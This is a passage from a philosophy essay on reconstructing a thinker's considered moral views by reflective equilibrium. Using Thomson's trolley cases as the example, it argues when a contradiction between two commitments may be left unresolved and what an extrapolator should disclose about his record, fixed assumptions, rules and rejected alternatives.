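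The argument for leaving such a contradiction unresolved is that the thinker never chose which commitment to give up. If the evidence favors neither s2 nor s4, the extrapolator would be choosing for her, and readers might think the choice was hers. The contradiction may also be the most informative thing in her record, because it shows that two considerations mattered to her and that she hadn't decided between them. Resolving it would make it look as if one of them had never troubled her.

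The argument against leaving the conflict unresolved is that an inconsistent position gives no clear guidance on the disputed case. An engineer who consults it about diverting a flood from five people to one will find support for both answers. If he has to act, he will choose the one he prefers, perhaps without noticing that he has resolved the conflict on the thinker's behalf. He may also know her work less well than the extrapolator does.

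The engineer could avoid violating either commitment by leaving the sluice closed. s2 permits the bystander to turn the trolley but doesn't require it, and s4 forbids it, so a bystander who does nothing complies with both. But this fully satisfies s4 and makes the permission in s2 useless. If the thinker cared about s2 because she wanted to save the five, she would hardly regard the result as neutral. The approach also fails if both commitments impose requirements. If one requires that the slower potter earn more and the other forbids it, no wage satisfies both.

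I think an extrapolator may leave an inconsistency unresolved as long as he doesn't present it as the thinker's endpoint. He can report that she accepted both s2 and s4, that reflection would have required her to change something, and that the evidence doesn't show what. To claim that she would still accept the whole contradictory set after reflection, he would need evidence that she had noticed the conflict and was willing to live with it.

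He can also keep the contradiction from affecting everything else. All the minimal repairs keep the verdicts on the judge and the footbridge, so if he considers only minimal repairs, he can still attribute those verdicts to the thinker and withhold a verdict only on cases like the switch and the flood.

Leaving the conflict unresolved is appropriate when the thinker is dead and her record provides no basis for a choice, or when she is unavailable and nothing urgent depends on the answer. If she is alive and available, the person extrapolating her view should show her the conflict, and leave it unresolved only if she can't or won't decide.

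### What an extrapolation should disclose

Whichever policy he follows, the extrapolator should give readers enough information to check his work and to see where another choice would have changed the result. At a minimum, he should disclose:

- **The record.** He should list the writings and other evidence he used, with dates, and explain what he excluded. He should also say how he interpreted doubtful passages, for example whether he took a general statement as a commitment or only as a candidate theory.
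- **What he held fixed.** For each commitment, background belief or inference that he didn't allow to change, he should say at which stage he fixed it and why. If he used a formal model, this includes the list of sentences and the arguments connecting them.
- **The rule.** He should say how he decided which commitment yields, and whether the rule came from the thinker or from him. Beisbart and colleagues summarise one lesson of their model as "no RE without trade-offs", where RE stands for reflective equilibrium. An extrapolator who uses the model should therefore disclose the weights and how he handled ties.
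- **The rivals he rejected.** He should describe the other endpoints he found, explain why he rejected them, and say which answers would have been different. He should also say how confident he is in his choice. Blau warns against trying to prove a claim by looking only for evidence that fits it, and readers can check for this more easily if they can see the alternatives.

An extrapolator working on Thomson in 1990 could have met these requirements in a short paragraph. He might have written that he relied on her 1976 and 1985 papers, held fixed her view that turning the trolley is killing, and kept whichever commitment she seemed to hold more firmly. He might then have concluded that she would, on reflection, still permit the bystander to turn the trolley. He could have added that the main rival was an endpoint at which she accepted s4 and gave up that permission, and that he rejected it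 because she had written that there was "no doubt" about the permission. The rival endpoint would also have forbidden diverting floods and avalanches.

Readers in 2008 could then have seen which of his choices to question. They might have asked whether "no doubt" was good evidence of how firmly she held the permission, given her hesitation about the nail file. But he could not have disclosed the cases and principles he never thought of, so he should also list the ones he did consider. A reader who knows of another can then add it and see whether the endpoint changes.
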